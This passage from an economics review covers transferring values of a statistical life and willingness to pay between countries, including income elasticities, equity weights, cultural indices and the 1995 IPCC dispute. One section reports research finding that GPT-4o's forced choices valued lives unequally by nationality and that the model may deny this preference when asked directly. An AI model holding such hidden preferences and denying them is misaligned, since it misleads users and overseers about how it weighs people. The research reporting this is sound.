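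Selective publication can also distort the estimates. Masterman and Viscusi note that small and negative VSLs are less likely to be published, which tends to inflate the elasticity. Correcting for this barely changed their average result, but it lowered the elasticity among the highest VSLs from 1.46 to 0.78.

### Elasticities for poorer countries

Hammitt and Robinson argue for an elasticity above 1 in very poor countries. In 2007, income per head was about $46,000 in the United States and $1,900 in Sub-Saharan Africa. At a US VSL of $6.3 million, an American would pay $630, or 1.4 per cent of income, to lower the risk of death by 1 in 10,000. With an elasticity of 0, a person in Sub-Saharan Africa would also pay $630, a third of a year's income. With an elasticity of 0.5, that person would pay $130, or 7 per cent of income, and with an elasticity of 1, $26, the same share as in the United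 States. Hammitt and Robinson expect very poor people to pay a smaller share than Americans, because they must first pay for food and shelter and often have cheaper ways to protect their lives.

Masterman and Viscusi reply that nobody knows the right share, and that estimating it is better than assuming it. In their data, the elasticity was about 1.0 for VSLs below $2 million and between 0.55 and 0.85 above that, depending on the controls. An earlier study of wages by the same economists found similar elasticities of about 1.1 outside the United States and 0.5 to 0.7 within it.

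They therefore transfer values in two steps. They use an elasticity of 0.85 from the United States' income level down to $8,809 per head, where the VSL reaches $2 million, and an elasticity of 1.0 below that. For an average low-income economy, with an income of $621 per head, this gives a VSL of $140,000, compared with $107,000 using a constant elasticity of 1.

*Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O’Keeffe, 2019) recommends a higher default elasticity, 1.5, for low- and middle-income countries. The researchers searched for studies in 172 countries and found 26 that met their criteria, from only 15 countries. For each result, they calculated the elasticity that would link it to the US value. These elasticities averaged 1.5 and ranged from 1.1 to 2.6.

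This average depends partly on how they selected results. They dropped 12 of the 27 because the VSL was implausibly high or low relative to national income. A result counted as too high if its ratio of VSL to income was above the US ratio of about 160. In a country poorer than the United States, a ratio above the US one means an elasticity below 1, so dropping those results ensured that the average would exceed 1. Dropping the low results, with a VSL under 20 times income, also removed some of the highest elasticities. The figure of 1.5 therefore describes the results that the researchers considered plausible, and they acknowledge that even these show no clear relationship between VSL and income.

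A World Bank study of road safety produced a much steeper line for poorer countries. Milligan, Kopp and colleagues (2014), in *Value of a Statistical Life in Road Safety*, used only survey estimates that were sensitive to the size of the risk reduction, and fitted separate equations to 123 estimates from developing countries and 185 from high-income ones:

- Developing countries: VSL = 0.00013732 × income^2.478
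- High-income countries: VSL = 8,247.4 × income^0.693

Income is GDP per head in 2005 international dollars, which adjust for differences in purchasing power. At an income of $20,000, the two equations give similar values of $6.2 million and $7.9 million. At $3,000, the developing-country equation gives about $57,000 and the high-income equation gives $2.1 million. Using the high-income equation for the poorer country would overstate the VSL by a factor of about 37.

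Half of the transfer errors from the developing-country equation were between −22 and +20 per cent, which is better than in most of the tests in the previous section. Milligan and colleagues had surveys from developing countries, so they did not have to extrapolate from rich countries. Their equation does not cover incomes below $1,268 because they had no data for them.

Milligan and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about 2.5 for poorer countries, while Masterman and Viscusi estimated about 1.0, even though both started from the OECD's earlier database of surveys. The difference must come largely from which estimates they kept or added and how they analysed them. Evidence from the poorest countries could help settle the question, but there is hardly any. Masterman and Viscusi had no estimates from low-income countries, and all 15 countries in the review by Robinson and colleagues are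 now middle- or high-income.

### A worked example

Suppose someone asks an AI advisor whether to buy a $30 motorcycle helmet, and wearing it would reduce their risk of death over the next year by 1 in 10,000. These figures are invented. At the OECD's US VSL of $8.5 million, the helmet is worth $8.5 million / 10,000, or $850, to an average American, so the advisor should recommend it.

Now suppose the question comes from a country with a twentieth of US income. The helmet's value there is $850 × (1/20)^e:

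- With e = 0.5, it is worth $190.
- With e = 1, it is worth $42.50.
- With e = 1.5, it is worth $9.50.

At $30, the helmet is worth buying if the elasticity is 0.5 or 1, but not if it is 1.5. The OECD uses 0.5 as a test value only for rich countries. For poorer countries, its default of 1 and its test value of 1.5 still lead to opposite advice.

Hammitt and Robinson suggest calculating the breakeven VSL, at which the decision changes. For the helmet it is $30 × 10,000, or $300,000, and the elasticity that produces it is ln(850/30) / ln 20, or about 1.12. The OECD's estimate across countries was 1.11, which makes the helmet worth $30.66. The ends of its confidence interval give values of $115 and $8.18. The best available estimate therefore doesn't settle whether this buyer should buy the $30 helmet, although it does show that a $5 helmet would be worth buying and a $200 one wouldn't.

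Income may not be the only thing to adjust for. Milligan and colleagues found that people in developing countries valued reducing traffic risks less than reducing other risks, while the reverse was true in high-income countries. A US value for road safety could therefore be too high for the poorer country even after adjusting for income with the right elasticity.

### How uncertainty grows with the income gap

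The same uncertainty about e matters far more for some pairs of countries than for others. The table shows what an $850 benefit in the richer country is worth in the poorer one.

| Ratio of the two incomes | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | $760 | $680 | $608 |
| 2 | $601 | $425 | $301 |
| 5 | $380 | $170 | $76 |
| 20 | $190 | $42.50 | $9.50 |
| 50 | $120 | $17 | $2.40 |

In each row, the ratio of the highest value to the lowest equals R, the ratio of the higher income to the lower, because R^1.5 / R^0.5 = R.

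This is why the typical error of about 40 per cent is an unreliable guide to transfers from rich countries to poor ones. If an analyst uses an elasticity of 1 when the true figure is 1.5, the transferred value is too high by a factor of √R. When one country is twice as rich as the other, the error is 41 per cent, about the same as the typical one. When it is twenty times as rich, the error is 347 per cent. If the true elasticity is 0.5 instead, the transferred value is too low, by 29 per cent in the first case and 78 per cent in the second. Differences in culture or survey design add further errors.

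Analysts can narrow the range by starting from a closer source population. The OECD advises scaling from the smallest country group to which the target belongs, so its VSL for Tanzania starts from the average for low- and middle-income countries. Average income in that group is about 3.6 times Tanzania's, judging by the OECD's figures, so raising the elasticity from 1 to 1.5 roughly halves the VSL. US income was 38 times Tanzania's in 2007, according to Hammitt and Robinson's figures, so the same change in elasticity would divide a VSL scaled from the US value by about six.

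Using country groups makes the VSL jump at the boundary between them. A country with a GDP per head of $13,485 would have a VSL of $1.7 million if the OECD classed it as high-income and $1.1 million if it did not. The OECD suggests that analysts could average the two. Where a country has its own valuation studies, the OECD says it may be better to use those instead of a transferred value.

The income gap also depends on how analysts convert currencies. In 2015, income per head in Malawi was $340 at exchange rates but $1,120 after adjusting for purchasing power, according to Robinson and colleagues. The United States was therefore about 170 times as rich at exchange rates, or about 52 times as rich after the adjustment. With an elasticity of 1, both methods give the same VSL in local currency, because it is the same multiple of local income either way. With an elasticity of 1.5, the purchasing-power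 method gives a value about 1.8 times as high.

National average income can also be a poor guide to the incomes of people in a valuation study. Of ten studies in Robinson and colleagues' review that reported respondents' individual incomes, six had an average income within 50 per cent of national income per head. In the other four, average income ranged from 29 to 290 per cent of the national figure.

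### Whether the adjustment reduces errors

The Baltic Sea is a good test of income adjustment because the nine countries that share it have substantially different incomes. Researchers ran identical surveys in all nine at the same time, asking people what they would pay for cleaner sea water, so the good being valued was largely the same for everyone. *Performance of different approaches in international benefit transfer* (Ahtiainen, Artell and colleagues, 2015) used the surveys to compare unadjusted transfer, transfer scaled by income and function transfer. Scaling by income had the lowest average error and did best on the minimum tolerance level, which is the smallest margin of error at which the transferred and local values pass a statistical test of equivalence.

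In *Choosing a Functional Form for an International Benefit Transfer*, the same four researchers (Czajkowski, Ahtiainen and colleagues, 2017) then tested whether a better equation would change the result. They tried several equations relating income to WTP, some with additional variables supported by economic theory. Some fitted the survey data better, but that did not necessarily make their transfers more accurate. Scaling by income with an elasticity of 1 still performed best, and adding variables made the transfers less accurate. The researchers explain that a relationship within a country, or within one group of countries, may not hold between countries. For instance, richer Swedes might pay only a little more than poorer Swedes, even if Swedes on average pay much more than Latvians.

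An earlier test, Czajkowski and Ščasný's *Study on benefit transfer in an international setting* (2010), pointed the same way. It compared surveys of lake water quality in Poland and the Czech Republic with the two Norwegian surveys on which they were modelled. The results supported an elasticity of 1 where incomes differed greatly. Using local incomes instead of GDP per head also made transfers more accurate.

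Adjusting for income does not always help, as Ready and colleagues found for ill health in five European countries and Barton and Mourato found for Portugal and Costa Rica. It can remove only the error that comes from income, and it can increase the total error if another difference between the populations offsets the effect of income. The successful tests concern water quality, not risks to life, and none of the countries around the Baltic is poor by world standards. These tests support scaling by income as a default, but they can't show whether an elasticity of 1 remains accurate when one country is twenty or fifty times as rich as another.

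### A lower bound on the value

When local data are missing, economic theory offers a partial check on very low values. Hammitt and Robinson argue that a person's VSL should be at least as large as their expected income, and the consumption it pays for, over the rest of their life. Survival makes that consumption possible, and people also value being alive for other reasons, such as time with their families.

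The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the probability of surviving, c the person's future consumption and u(c) the utility they get from it, and let the utility of being dead be zero. Expected utility is p × u(c). The VSL is the amount of consumption the person would give up per unit of extra survival probability while staying equally well off:

VSL = u(c) / (p × u′(c))

Here u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. Economists usually assume that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The average dollar then adds more utility than the last one, so u(c)/c is greater than u′(c). Since p is at most 1, the VSL must be greater than c. If u(c) = √c, for example, the VSL is at least twice future consumption. The argument can fail if a life with very low consumption is worse than death, because the first dollars then only bring utility up to zero.

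Hammitt and Robinson compared this bound with values transferred from the United States. They calculated the income that an adult halfway through an average lifespan could still expect, and discounted it at 3 per cent a year.

| Country | Annual income per head | Future income | VSL, e = 1 | VSL, e = 1.5 | VSL, e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | $5,370 | $126,506 | $737,900 | $252,500 | $86,400 |
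| India | $2,740 | $64,310 | $376,500 | $92,000 | $22,500 |
| Tanzania | $1,200 | $26,361 | $164,900 | $26,700 | $4,300 |
| Uganda | $920 | $20,515 | $126,400 | $17,900 | $2,500 |
| Liberia | $290 | $6,773 | $39,800 | $3,200 | $300 |

With an elasticity of 1, the VSL is well above future income in every country. With 1.5, it is only just above future income in Tanzania and falls below it in Uganda and Liberia. With 2, it is below future income in all five countries. Hammitt and Robinson advise analysts to test the effect of replacing such values with future income or consumption. Robinson and colleagues later turned this into a rule that sets the minimum VSL at 20 times annual income per head, assuming that an average adult has at least 20 years left to live.

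The developing-country equation from Milligan and colleagues gives values below this minimum at incomes under about $3,100. With Robinson and colleagues' default elasticity of 1.5, the minimum applies only in countries with incomes below about 1/64 of the US level. The helmet buyer's income is a twentieth of the US average of $57,900, so the minimum VSL is also $57,900 and the helmet is worth at least $5.79. This rules out an elasticity of 2, which would value the helmet at $2.13, but not an elasticity of 1.5, so the buyer still can't tell whether the helmet is worth $30.

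## Whether an advisor should scale values by income

Scaling values by income predicts roughly what people in another country would pay. Whether an AI advisor should act on that prediction is a separate question, because people with little money pay less even for things they care about a great deal. A low willingness to pay can come from weak concern or a small budget, and the amount alone does not show which.

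### Separating taste from budget

A person's WTP for a small improvement is the extra utility it brings, divided by the extra utility of one more dollar:

WTP = marginal utility of the good / marginal utility of money

The numerator depends on taste and the denominator mostly on income. To see the effect of income alone, suppose that utility is additive, so that a person's enjoyment of the good does not depend on how rich they are. Suppose also that the utility of money is logarithmic, so that a one per cent raise is worth as much to a poor person as to a rich one:

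U = a × q + ln(y)

Here q is the quantity of the good, y is income and a is the strength of the person's taste for the good. One more unit of the good adds a to utility, and one more dollar adds 1/y. Therefore:

WTP = a / (1/y) = a × y

Willingness to pay (WTP) is proportional to income, so its income elasticity is 1. If two populations have the same taste, a = 0.01, but incomes of $60,000 and $3,000, people in the richer one would pay $600 for a unit of the good and people in the poorer one $30. Both would give up 1 per cent of their income, so the twentyfold gap comes from the difference in income, not from a difference in values.

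Money need not have logarithmic utility. If the utility of an extra dollar falls in proportion to y^η, then WTP = a × y^η, and the income elasticity equals η. The same twentyfold gap in WTP then has a different meaning for each value of η:

| η | Gap in WTP from income alone | What a twentyfold gap implies about taste |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5-fold | The richer population cares 4.5 times as much |
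| 1 | 20-fold | Both care equally |
| 1.5 | 89-fold | The poorer population cares 4.5 times as much |

Economists can estimate η from how people handle financial risk. But the table also relies on the assumption that a dollar matters equally to people with the same income, which no survey of choices can test.

Risks to life don't fit the additive formula, because survival is worth more to someone who can afford a comfortable life. The formula from the previous section, VSL = u(c) / (p × u′(c)), allows for this. Let u(c) = ln(c/c₀), where c₀ is the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. The VSL is then c × ln(c/c₀) / p, and its elasticity with respect to c is 1 + 1/ln(c/c₀). This is 1.5 for someone who consumes about seven times c₀ and 1.2 for someone who consumes a hundred times c₀. So elasticities above 1 in poor countries aren't evidence that people there care less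 about staying alive.

### Equity weights

An equity weight is a number by which an analyst multiplies a person's gains and losses in dollars, so that a dollar counts for more when it goes to someone poorer. The usual form is:

w = (Y_average / Y)^η

With logarithmic utility, η = 1 and the weight is average income divided by the person's own. This weight exactly cancels the scaling, because (a × Y) × (Y_average / Y) = a × Y_average, which is the same for everyone with the same taste. If the two populations above are equally large, average income is $31,500, the weights are 0.525 and 10.5, and the $600 and the $30 both become $315.

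For risks to life, the weights remove most of the gap between the two populations' values. If c₀ is $400 a year and people consume their whole income, the VSL in the richer population is about 50 times as high as in the poorer one. After weighting, it is still about 2.5 times as high, because the formula assigns more utility to a richer person's life. An analyst who wants all lives to count equally must make that a separate assumption.

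### Who pays

Someone who asks an advisor about spending their own money has a limited budget. Robinson and colleagues point out that whatever people spend on reducing risk is no longer available for other things. An advisor that used the $600 figure with a person on $3,000 a year could tell them to give up a fifth of their income for something they value at $30, which would mislead them even if the motive were egalitarian.

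Dividing a shared budget among people in several countries is different, since the people who benefit may not be the ones who pay. Suppose an aid agency asks an advisor whether to prevent one death in a country with US incomes or several deaths in a country where incomes are a twentieth as high. If the advisor scaled values by income with an elasticity of 1, it would prevent the one death in the richer country rather than as many as 19 in the poorer one. With an elasticity of 1.5, it would prevent the one death rather than as many as 89.

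Using a single value for everyone avoids that result but can cause other problems. For example, a programme might give each person in the poorer of the two populations a unit of the good at a cost of $50 per person. The table compares benefit with cost, using the $315 from above as the single value.

| Who pays the $50 | Values scaled by income | One value, costs unweighted | Equity weights on benefits and costs |
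|---|---|---|---|
| The person who benefits | $30 against $50: reject | $315 against $50: accept | $315 against $525: reject |
| A taxpayer in the richer population | $30 against $50: reject | $315 against $50: accept | $315 against $26.25: accept |

If the beneficiaries pay, an advisor that uses a single value would have them buy something they would rather not have. An advisor that uses scaled values would reject a programme paid for by rich taxpayers even when it would do far more good than harm by the utility function above. Only equity weights make the recommendation depend on who pays, because they apply to costs as well as benefits.

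Defenders of scaled values can still argue for them in the taxpayer's case. If the agency can give the recipient $50 in cash, the recipient would prefer that to a good they value at $30. Equity weighting gives the same ranking, since it counts $50 in the recipient's hands as $525. Recipients' own WTP is therefore a good guide to what form help should take, but a bad guide to how much help they should get. This argument is weaker when cash is not an option, as when a government decides how far to cut emissions that harm people abroad.

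### The case for different values and for one value

The OECD recommends different values for different countries by default, mainly because willingness to pay is strongly correlated with income per head. Robinson and colleagues give the ethical reason, which is that respecting individual preferences means using the amount that the affected people would themselves trade for the benefit. On this view, a lower value of a statistical life in Tanzania reflects Tanzanians' budgets and does not measure the worth of their lives.

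Governments do not consistently follow that principle within their own countries. The EPA uses a single VSL for rich and poor Americans, although respect for people's own trade-offs would seem to call for a lower figure in poorer towns. Robinson and colleagues accept this implication and note that analysts can adjust for subgroups whose incomes differ from the national average. Anyone who rejects such adjustments within a country but accepts them between countries needs to justify the difference.

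One possible reason is that citizens of a country share institutions and pay into a common budget. The OECD makes a similar exception for formally associated countries such as the members of the EU, which adopt common policies and typically have one vote each. It suggests that a single VSL could be more appropriate for them, such as its figure of $8.7 million, which gives each member state's income equal weight regardless of population. The OECD also says that analysts could consider a single value for policies on air pollution and climate change, which affect deaths in many countries.

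The argument for equity weights is that if a policy is meant to make people better off, dollars are only a proxy for utility, and a poor one when incomes differ twentyfold. The weakness of these weights is that someone has to choose η, and the choice matters as much as the elasticity did in the previous section. For an income ratio of 20, the poorer person's dollar counts 4.5 times as much as the richer person's if η = 0.5, and 89 times as much if η = 1.5. Many economists would rather leave redistribution to taxes and transfers, but no tax system redistributes between the United States and Tanzania on a comparable scale.

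### The IPCC dispute of 1995

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, faced this problem while preparing its Second Assessment Report. One chapter, by the economist David Pearce of University College London and others, estimated the social cost of global warming. It valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer developing ones, as the journalist Fred Pearce reported in *Global row over value of human life* (1995). The Independent gave the same range in pounds, from £940,000 to £62,500, and reported a value of £180,000 for people in the former Soviet Union.

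In April 1995 India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to ministers around the world that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory". At a meeting in Geneva in late July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed a summary of the chapter for policy makers. The objectors, who included Peru according to Down To Earth, wanted one value for every life, preferably the higher one. David Pearce refused to revise the chapter and called the dispute one of "scientific correctness versus political correctness".

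The values affected the conclusion. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, claimed that the work put the damage from doubling carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 per cent of gross world product, while preventing the doubling would cost more than 2 per cent. Governments could have read that as advice to do little. Pearce denied this and said the chapter contained plenty to justify action.

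He also granted that a common value might be legitimate, though the IPCC had not asked for one, and said that averaging the values would barely change the overall result. Whether that is right depends on where people die. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in five lives in a rich country, so that the average value is $380,000. Out of 100 deaths:

| Deaths in rich and poor countries | Unequal values | Average value for all | $1.5 million for all |
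|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 80, in line with population | $38 million | $38 million | $150 million |
| 10 and 90 | $24 million | $38 million | $150 million |

Using the average value for every life leaves the total unchanged if deaths are proportional to population, but The Independent reported that most would occur in developing countries. Using the higher value for everyone, as the delegates preferred, raises the total several times over in either case, though Pearce saw no scientific basis for doing so. The newspaper also cited calculations in which warming could cut the world's wealth by up to a quarter each year. They valued all lives equally but also included damage that the chapter had left out, so equal values explain only part of the difference from the chapter's estimate.

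Meyer also had an objection that did not depend on ethics. The chapter assumed that incomes in poor countries would stay low, while the IPCC's own emissions projections assumed that they would grow. If incomes grew by 3 per cent a year for fifty years, the VSL would rise more than fourfold at an income elasticity of 1. In line with Meyer's point, the OECD now advises analysts to raise the VSL in proportion to real income per head.

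The objectors won a change to the summary. According to Times Higher Education, the revised version said the authors would have reached the opposite conclusion had they valued all lives equally, which is hard to reconcile with Pearce's view that averaging would matter little. Meyer still opposed publishing the chapter at all. The IPCC's next assessment, in 2001, recommended that studies that put a monetary value on life use uniform weights based on average global income per head, to treat all human beings as equal, according to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007). This contradicts a later blog post, Global Dashboard's *How much is a life worth?*, which says the IPCC has avoided the subject since the dispute.

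Most economists who model climate damage have not followed that advice. The OECD finds that the most common approach is still to give each country its own VSL based on its income per person, often by scaling down a US figure.

### What language models do with income

Current models scale their advice to a household's income when the prompt states it. In the watershed survey described earlier, *Validity Without Ground Truth* cast each model as an adviser to a four-person household with an income of $35,000, $75,000 or $200,000. Across 69 comparisons, the WTP implied by the models' votes never fell as income rose, although many values at the top income exceeded the highest tax offered. For the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the implied income elasticities between the two lower incomes were 1.0 to 2.2. Stated-preference studies of people usually find elasticities well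 below 1.

Lowering household income from $75,000 to $35,000 would cut the recommended payment by 81 per cent at an elasticity of 2.2, but by only 26 per cent at 0.4. A model that scales too steeply could lead poorer households to reject improvements that similar households would choose to pay for. The study also does not rule out that the models applied a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income, without weighing the household's circumstances.

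*Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) found the opposite error in an earlier experiment with travel choices. The amount a language model would pay to save travel time rose steadily with income, but less steeply than it does among people. Whether a model adjusts too much or too little may therefore depend on the model and the good being valued.

Models also respond to income when they divide resources between people. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) had models choose between academics from different countries asking for the same kind of help. The larger models favoured the person from the Global South (the world's poorer countries). Income explained most of this preference, which was weak or absent when both people came from equally rich countries. Two small open-weight models instead favoured people from the Global North, Gemma in 85 per cent of choices and Llama in 70 per cent, and income had little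 effect on them. Claude declined to choose in 3.3 per cent of prompts, on the grounds that selecting by nationality alone would be discriminatory. The larger models behaved as if they applied an equity weight, though probably no developer had chosen its size.

#### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known measurements concern lives themselves. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave language models pairs of outcomes and asked which implied state of the world they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers asked each question many times, with the options in both orders, and fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is:

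P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To compare countries, they varied the number of lives, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = k × ln(N) + b

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, roughly ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. American lives ranked well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives ranked below Pakistani lives. When asked directly, the model may deny any such preference.

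These rates match none of the positions that economists defend. Scaling VSLs by income would value American lives far above Pakistani ones, and using a single VSL would value them equally. GPT-4o's choices instead valued Pakistani lives above American ones.

The size of the rates is much less certain than their direction. If k is the same for both countries, one Japanese life is worth exp((b_Japan − b_US) / k) American lives, so a weak response to the number of lives (a small k) inflates the rate. Suppose that every σ is 1 and that a model picks one Japanese life over one American life 69 per cent of the time, which implies a gap in utility of about 0.69. This preference gives a rate of 10 to 1 if k = 0.3, but about 3 to 1 if k = 0.6. Economists see a similar problem in surveys where people would pay almost as much to save a few birds as to save thousands.

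The wording of the questions also affects the results. The original questions ask which state of the world is better, not which group to rescue, so a model could treat them as a choice between two pieces of news. An independent rerun with the released code first reproduced the pattern, with an exchange rate of 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life. When the options spelled out that saving one group meant the death of the other, the rate fell to 1.7. When other researchers let GPT-4o give a neutral answer, it consistently treated lives as equal regardless of nationality. Forcing a choice turns even a slight leaning into a ranking, as does a survey without a "don't know" option. The Center for AI Safety now publishes country exchange rates for newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, with separate scores for each framing of the question.

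Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such values stay the same when the task changes. They gave five models the same choices as bare questions and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks. The ratios between utilities varied much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five tasks was 2.47 times the smallest, and for one pair in twenty it was more than 38 times the smallest.

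Trhlik and colleagues compared the utility of saving a life with that of receiving $1 million, and the ratio typically differed by a factor of 1.36 between any two tasks. That is close to the median transfer error of 39 per cent between human populations, although a ratio of utilities is not a price. Applying a model's values from one kind of writing to another may therefore cause about as much error as applying people's values from one place to another. A developer who wants an advisor to treat income in a particular way would do better to supply the VSL and any equity weight explicitly, and to have the advisor find out who pays before using them.

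## Adjusting for culture and for differences nobody measured

People with similar incomes can still put different values on the same improvement. Abou-Ali and Belhaj (2005), in *Does Benefit Transfer Always Work*, used identical questions to ask residents of Cairo in Egypt and Rabat-Salé in Morocco what they would pay to halve the air pollution from road traffic. WTP was higher in Rabat-Salé, although incomes in the two cities were similar and scaling by income would have predicted about the same WTP in both. Cairo also has more people and more vehicles, which might suggest a higher value there.

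The two cities have about the same income, y, so in the previous section's formula, WTP = a × y, they must differ in a. With survey data, though, a includes not just taste but also how dirty the air already is, whether people trust the authorities to spend the money well, and how they understood the question. Ready and colleagues found similar unexplained gaps between five European countries. Economists have tried to remove such gaps by scaling values for culture, adding more characteristics to the transfer equation, and pooling data from several countries.

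### A cultural index

Hynes, Norton and Hanley (2012), in *Accounting for Cultural Dimensions in Estimating the Value of Coastal Zone Ecosystem Services*, wanted to value the coast of Galway Bay in western Ireland, where there were few local studies. They collected 169 usable estimates from 95 studies, most of them foreign. To adjust for culture, they used data from GLOBE, a study of leadership and organisations that surveyed 17,000 people in 62 societies and scored each society on nine dimensions of culture, on a scale from 1 to 7. (Researchers have since used GLOBE to test language models as well.) The adjustment has four steps:

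1. **Choose the dimensions.** The researchers dropped three that they considered irrelevant to environmental values: in-group collectivism, institutional collectivism and gender egalitarianism. They kept future orientation, humane orientation, uncertainty avoidance (a preference for order and rules), performance orientation, assertiveness and power distance (how unequally a society shares out power).
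2. **Reverse some of the scores.** They expected societies that score high on performance orientation, assertiveness or power distance to value ecosystems less, so they replaced each of these scores with 7 minus the score.
3. **Add up the six scores**, giving each the same weight.
4. **Multiply the source value by the ratio of the totals**, C = target total / source total.

With the income adjustment included, the formula is:

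WTP_target = WTP_source × (Y_target / Y_source)^e × C

They set e at 1. For a Spanish study, the income ratio is 1.24 and C is 1.17, so a value of €20 becomes 20 × 1.24 × 1.17, or about €29. For an American study the figures are 0.83 and 1.06, and €20 becomes €17.60.

The cultural adjustment made little difference. With income scaling alone, the bay's ecosystem services were valued at about €253 million a year. Adjusting for culture as well raised this by 4.5 per cent, to €265 million. For the four services with local estimates to compare against, the average transfer error fell from 42 to 39 per cent. The error fell for three of them and rose slightly for the fourth.

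Hynes and colleagues explain that 85 per cent of their estimates came from a group of culturally similar countries that includes Ireland, Britain and the United States, so C was usually close to 1. They expect a bigger effect when analysts transfer values from these countries to places such as Colombia or South Korea.

But the index could not have changed the values much anywhere. Across the countries in their table, C runs from 0.90 for Denmark to 1.23 for Hungary, while the income ratio runs from 0.49 to 33.85. Even a transfer between Hungary and Denmark, the two extremes, would change a value by a factor of only 1.37, about the size of a typical transfer error. The researchers cite an earlier test that used the same coastal survey in China, Japan and South Korea and had mean errors of 97 to 243 per cent. They say multiplying the Korean values by 0.85 would have reduced the errors, but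 if a transferred value is twice the local one, this lowers the error only from 100 to 70 per cent.

### Why culture should not scale like income

Scaling in proportion makes sense for income because income has a true zero, so $40,000 is twice $20,000. A cultural score has no true zero, since the numbers 1 to 7 are only labels for answers. The ratio of two scores therefore depends on which numbers the researchers chose as labels.

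Suppose the target population's total is 24 and the source population's is 20, so C is 1.20. If GLOBE had numbered the answers from 0 to 6, the three scores that are not reversed would each be one point lower. The totals would be 21 and 17, and C would be 1.24. If the researchers had instead reversed scores by subtracting them from 8, which keeps them between 1 and 7, the totals would be 27 and 23, and C would be 1.17. The transferred value changes even though people's answers are the same in all three cases.

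Adding the scores is also hard to justify because it assumes that one point of humane orientation affects WTP as much as one point of uncertainty avoidance, which nobody has shown. Even the direction of an effect can be unclear. People who dislike change might pay more to preserve a coastline but less for a new policy to clean it up.

The cultural index may partly repeat the income adjustment, because the index and income per head have a correlation of 0.35 across the 62 societies. Culture may still add something, since income and the cultural total each had a significant effect when Hynes and colleagues fitted an equation to their source estimates. Estimating the weight of each dimension from such data would be better than assuming that all six matter equally, but it would require valuation studies from a much wider range of cultures.

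The survey in Cairo and Rabat-Salé offers a rough check on the index. C is 1.01 for Egypt and 1.17 for Morocco, so Morocco has the lower total. The index would therefore reduce a value transferred from Cairo to Rabat-Salé by 14 per cent, although people in Rabat-Salé were willing to pay more. Adjusting for the national incomes in the same table would reduce it by another 25 per cent, even though the two cities had similar incomes. One comparison can't refute the index, especially as the researchers designed it for ecosystems, not air quality. But income could not explain the gap here, and the cultural adjustment would have made the error larger.

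### Adding characteristics and pooling countries

Analysts can ask respondents about more than their income. Brouwer, Martin-Ortega and colleagues (2015), in *Improving value transfer through socio-economic adjustments in a multicountry choice experiment*, did this by giving the same choice experiment on water conservation to about 1,250 people in regions of Greece, Italy, Spain and Australia that regularly run short of water. Respondents chose among two plans and the current situation. The plans differed in the ecological state of local waters, how often households would face limits on outdoor water use, and how much the annual water bill would rise.

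The researchers fitted three equations in each country. The first used only the features of the plans and assumed that everyone had the same preferences. The second let the strength of each preference vary at random from person to person. The third added income, experience of past water restrictions, and whether the respondent thought the environment should come first when water is scarce.

For transfers between the three European countries, the average error was 76 per cent with the first equation and 64 per cent with the second. The characteristics added in the third equation did not reduce the average error further. Letting preferences vary better describes how people within the source population differ from one another, but it can't show how the target population differs from them.

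Much of the difference between Greek and Italian values remained unexplained. Average household income was €19,565 in the Greek sample and €18,530 in the Italian one, a gap of only 6 per cent. Yet transferring Greek values to Italy without adjustment gave errors of 90 to 203 per cent, depending on the policy, so the Greek values were roughly two to three times the Italian ones. With the third equation, the errors were still 94 to 192 per cent.

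The same experience could also have opposite effects in different countries. Italians who had lived through water restrictions were more likely to choose a plan that cost money, while Spaniards and Australians who had lived through them were less likely to. An analyst who used the Italian equation in a part of Spain with many past restrictions would raise the estimate when they should lower it.

Pooling countries helped more. Predicting each European country's values from the other two combined, instead of one at a time, cut the average error across the three equations from 70 to 45 per cent. It worked best for Spain, where the third equation, fitted to Greek and Italian data, came within 5 per cent of the local value for all five policies tested. The errors from the two countries probably offset each other, because Spaniards valued cleaner waters more than Italians but less than Greeks.

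Italians valued cleaner waters least, and pooling did not help predict their values. With the third equation, estimates from Greek and Spanish data together missed the Italian values by 30 to 100 per cent, while estimates from Spanish data alone missed by 11 to 56 per cent. A pool is therefore more useful for a population whose values lie in its middle than for one at its edge. This may partly explain why Lindhjem and Navrud found larger errors when they averaged forest studies from several Nordic countries. An analyst without a local survey can't tell where in the pool the target population lies.

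### When a simple average does better

In *Making benefit transfers work*, Bateman, Brouwer and colleagues (2009) argue that the transfer procedure should depend on how similar the populations are. They surveyed 3,589 people in Belgium, Denmark, Norway, the United Kingdom and Lithuania about their willingness to pay (WTP) for cleaner rivers and lakes. Incomes in the Lithuanian sample were 23 to 38 per cent of those in the other four, after adjusting for purchasing power. The researchers predicted each country's WTP from the other countries combined, first with all five countries and then without Lithuania.

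| How Bateman and colleagues predicted WTP | Average error with Lithuania | Average error without Lithuania |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 116% | 47% |
| Equation with size of improvement and distances | 94% | 89% |
| Same equation plus income | 61% | 69% |
| Same equation plus income, age and urban residence | 77% | 68% |

The distances are from the respondent's home to the improved water and to the nearest alternative. Economic theory predicts that these distances, the size of the improvement and income affect willingness to pay everywhere, but it makes no such prediction about age or living in a town. Adding those two variables improved the equation's fit to the survey data but raised the transfer error from 61 to 77 per cent when Lithuania was included. Without Lithuania, the error barely changed.

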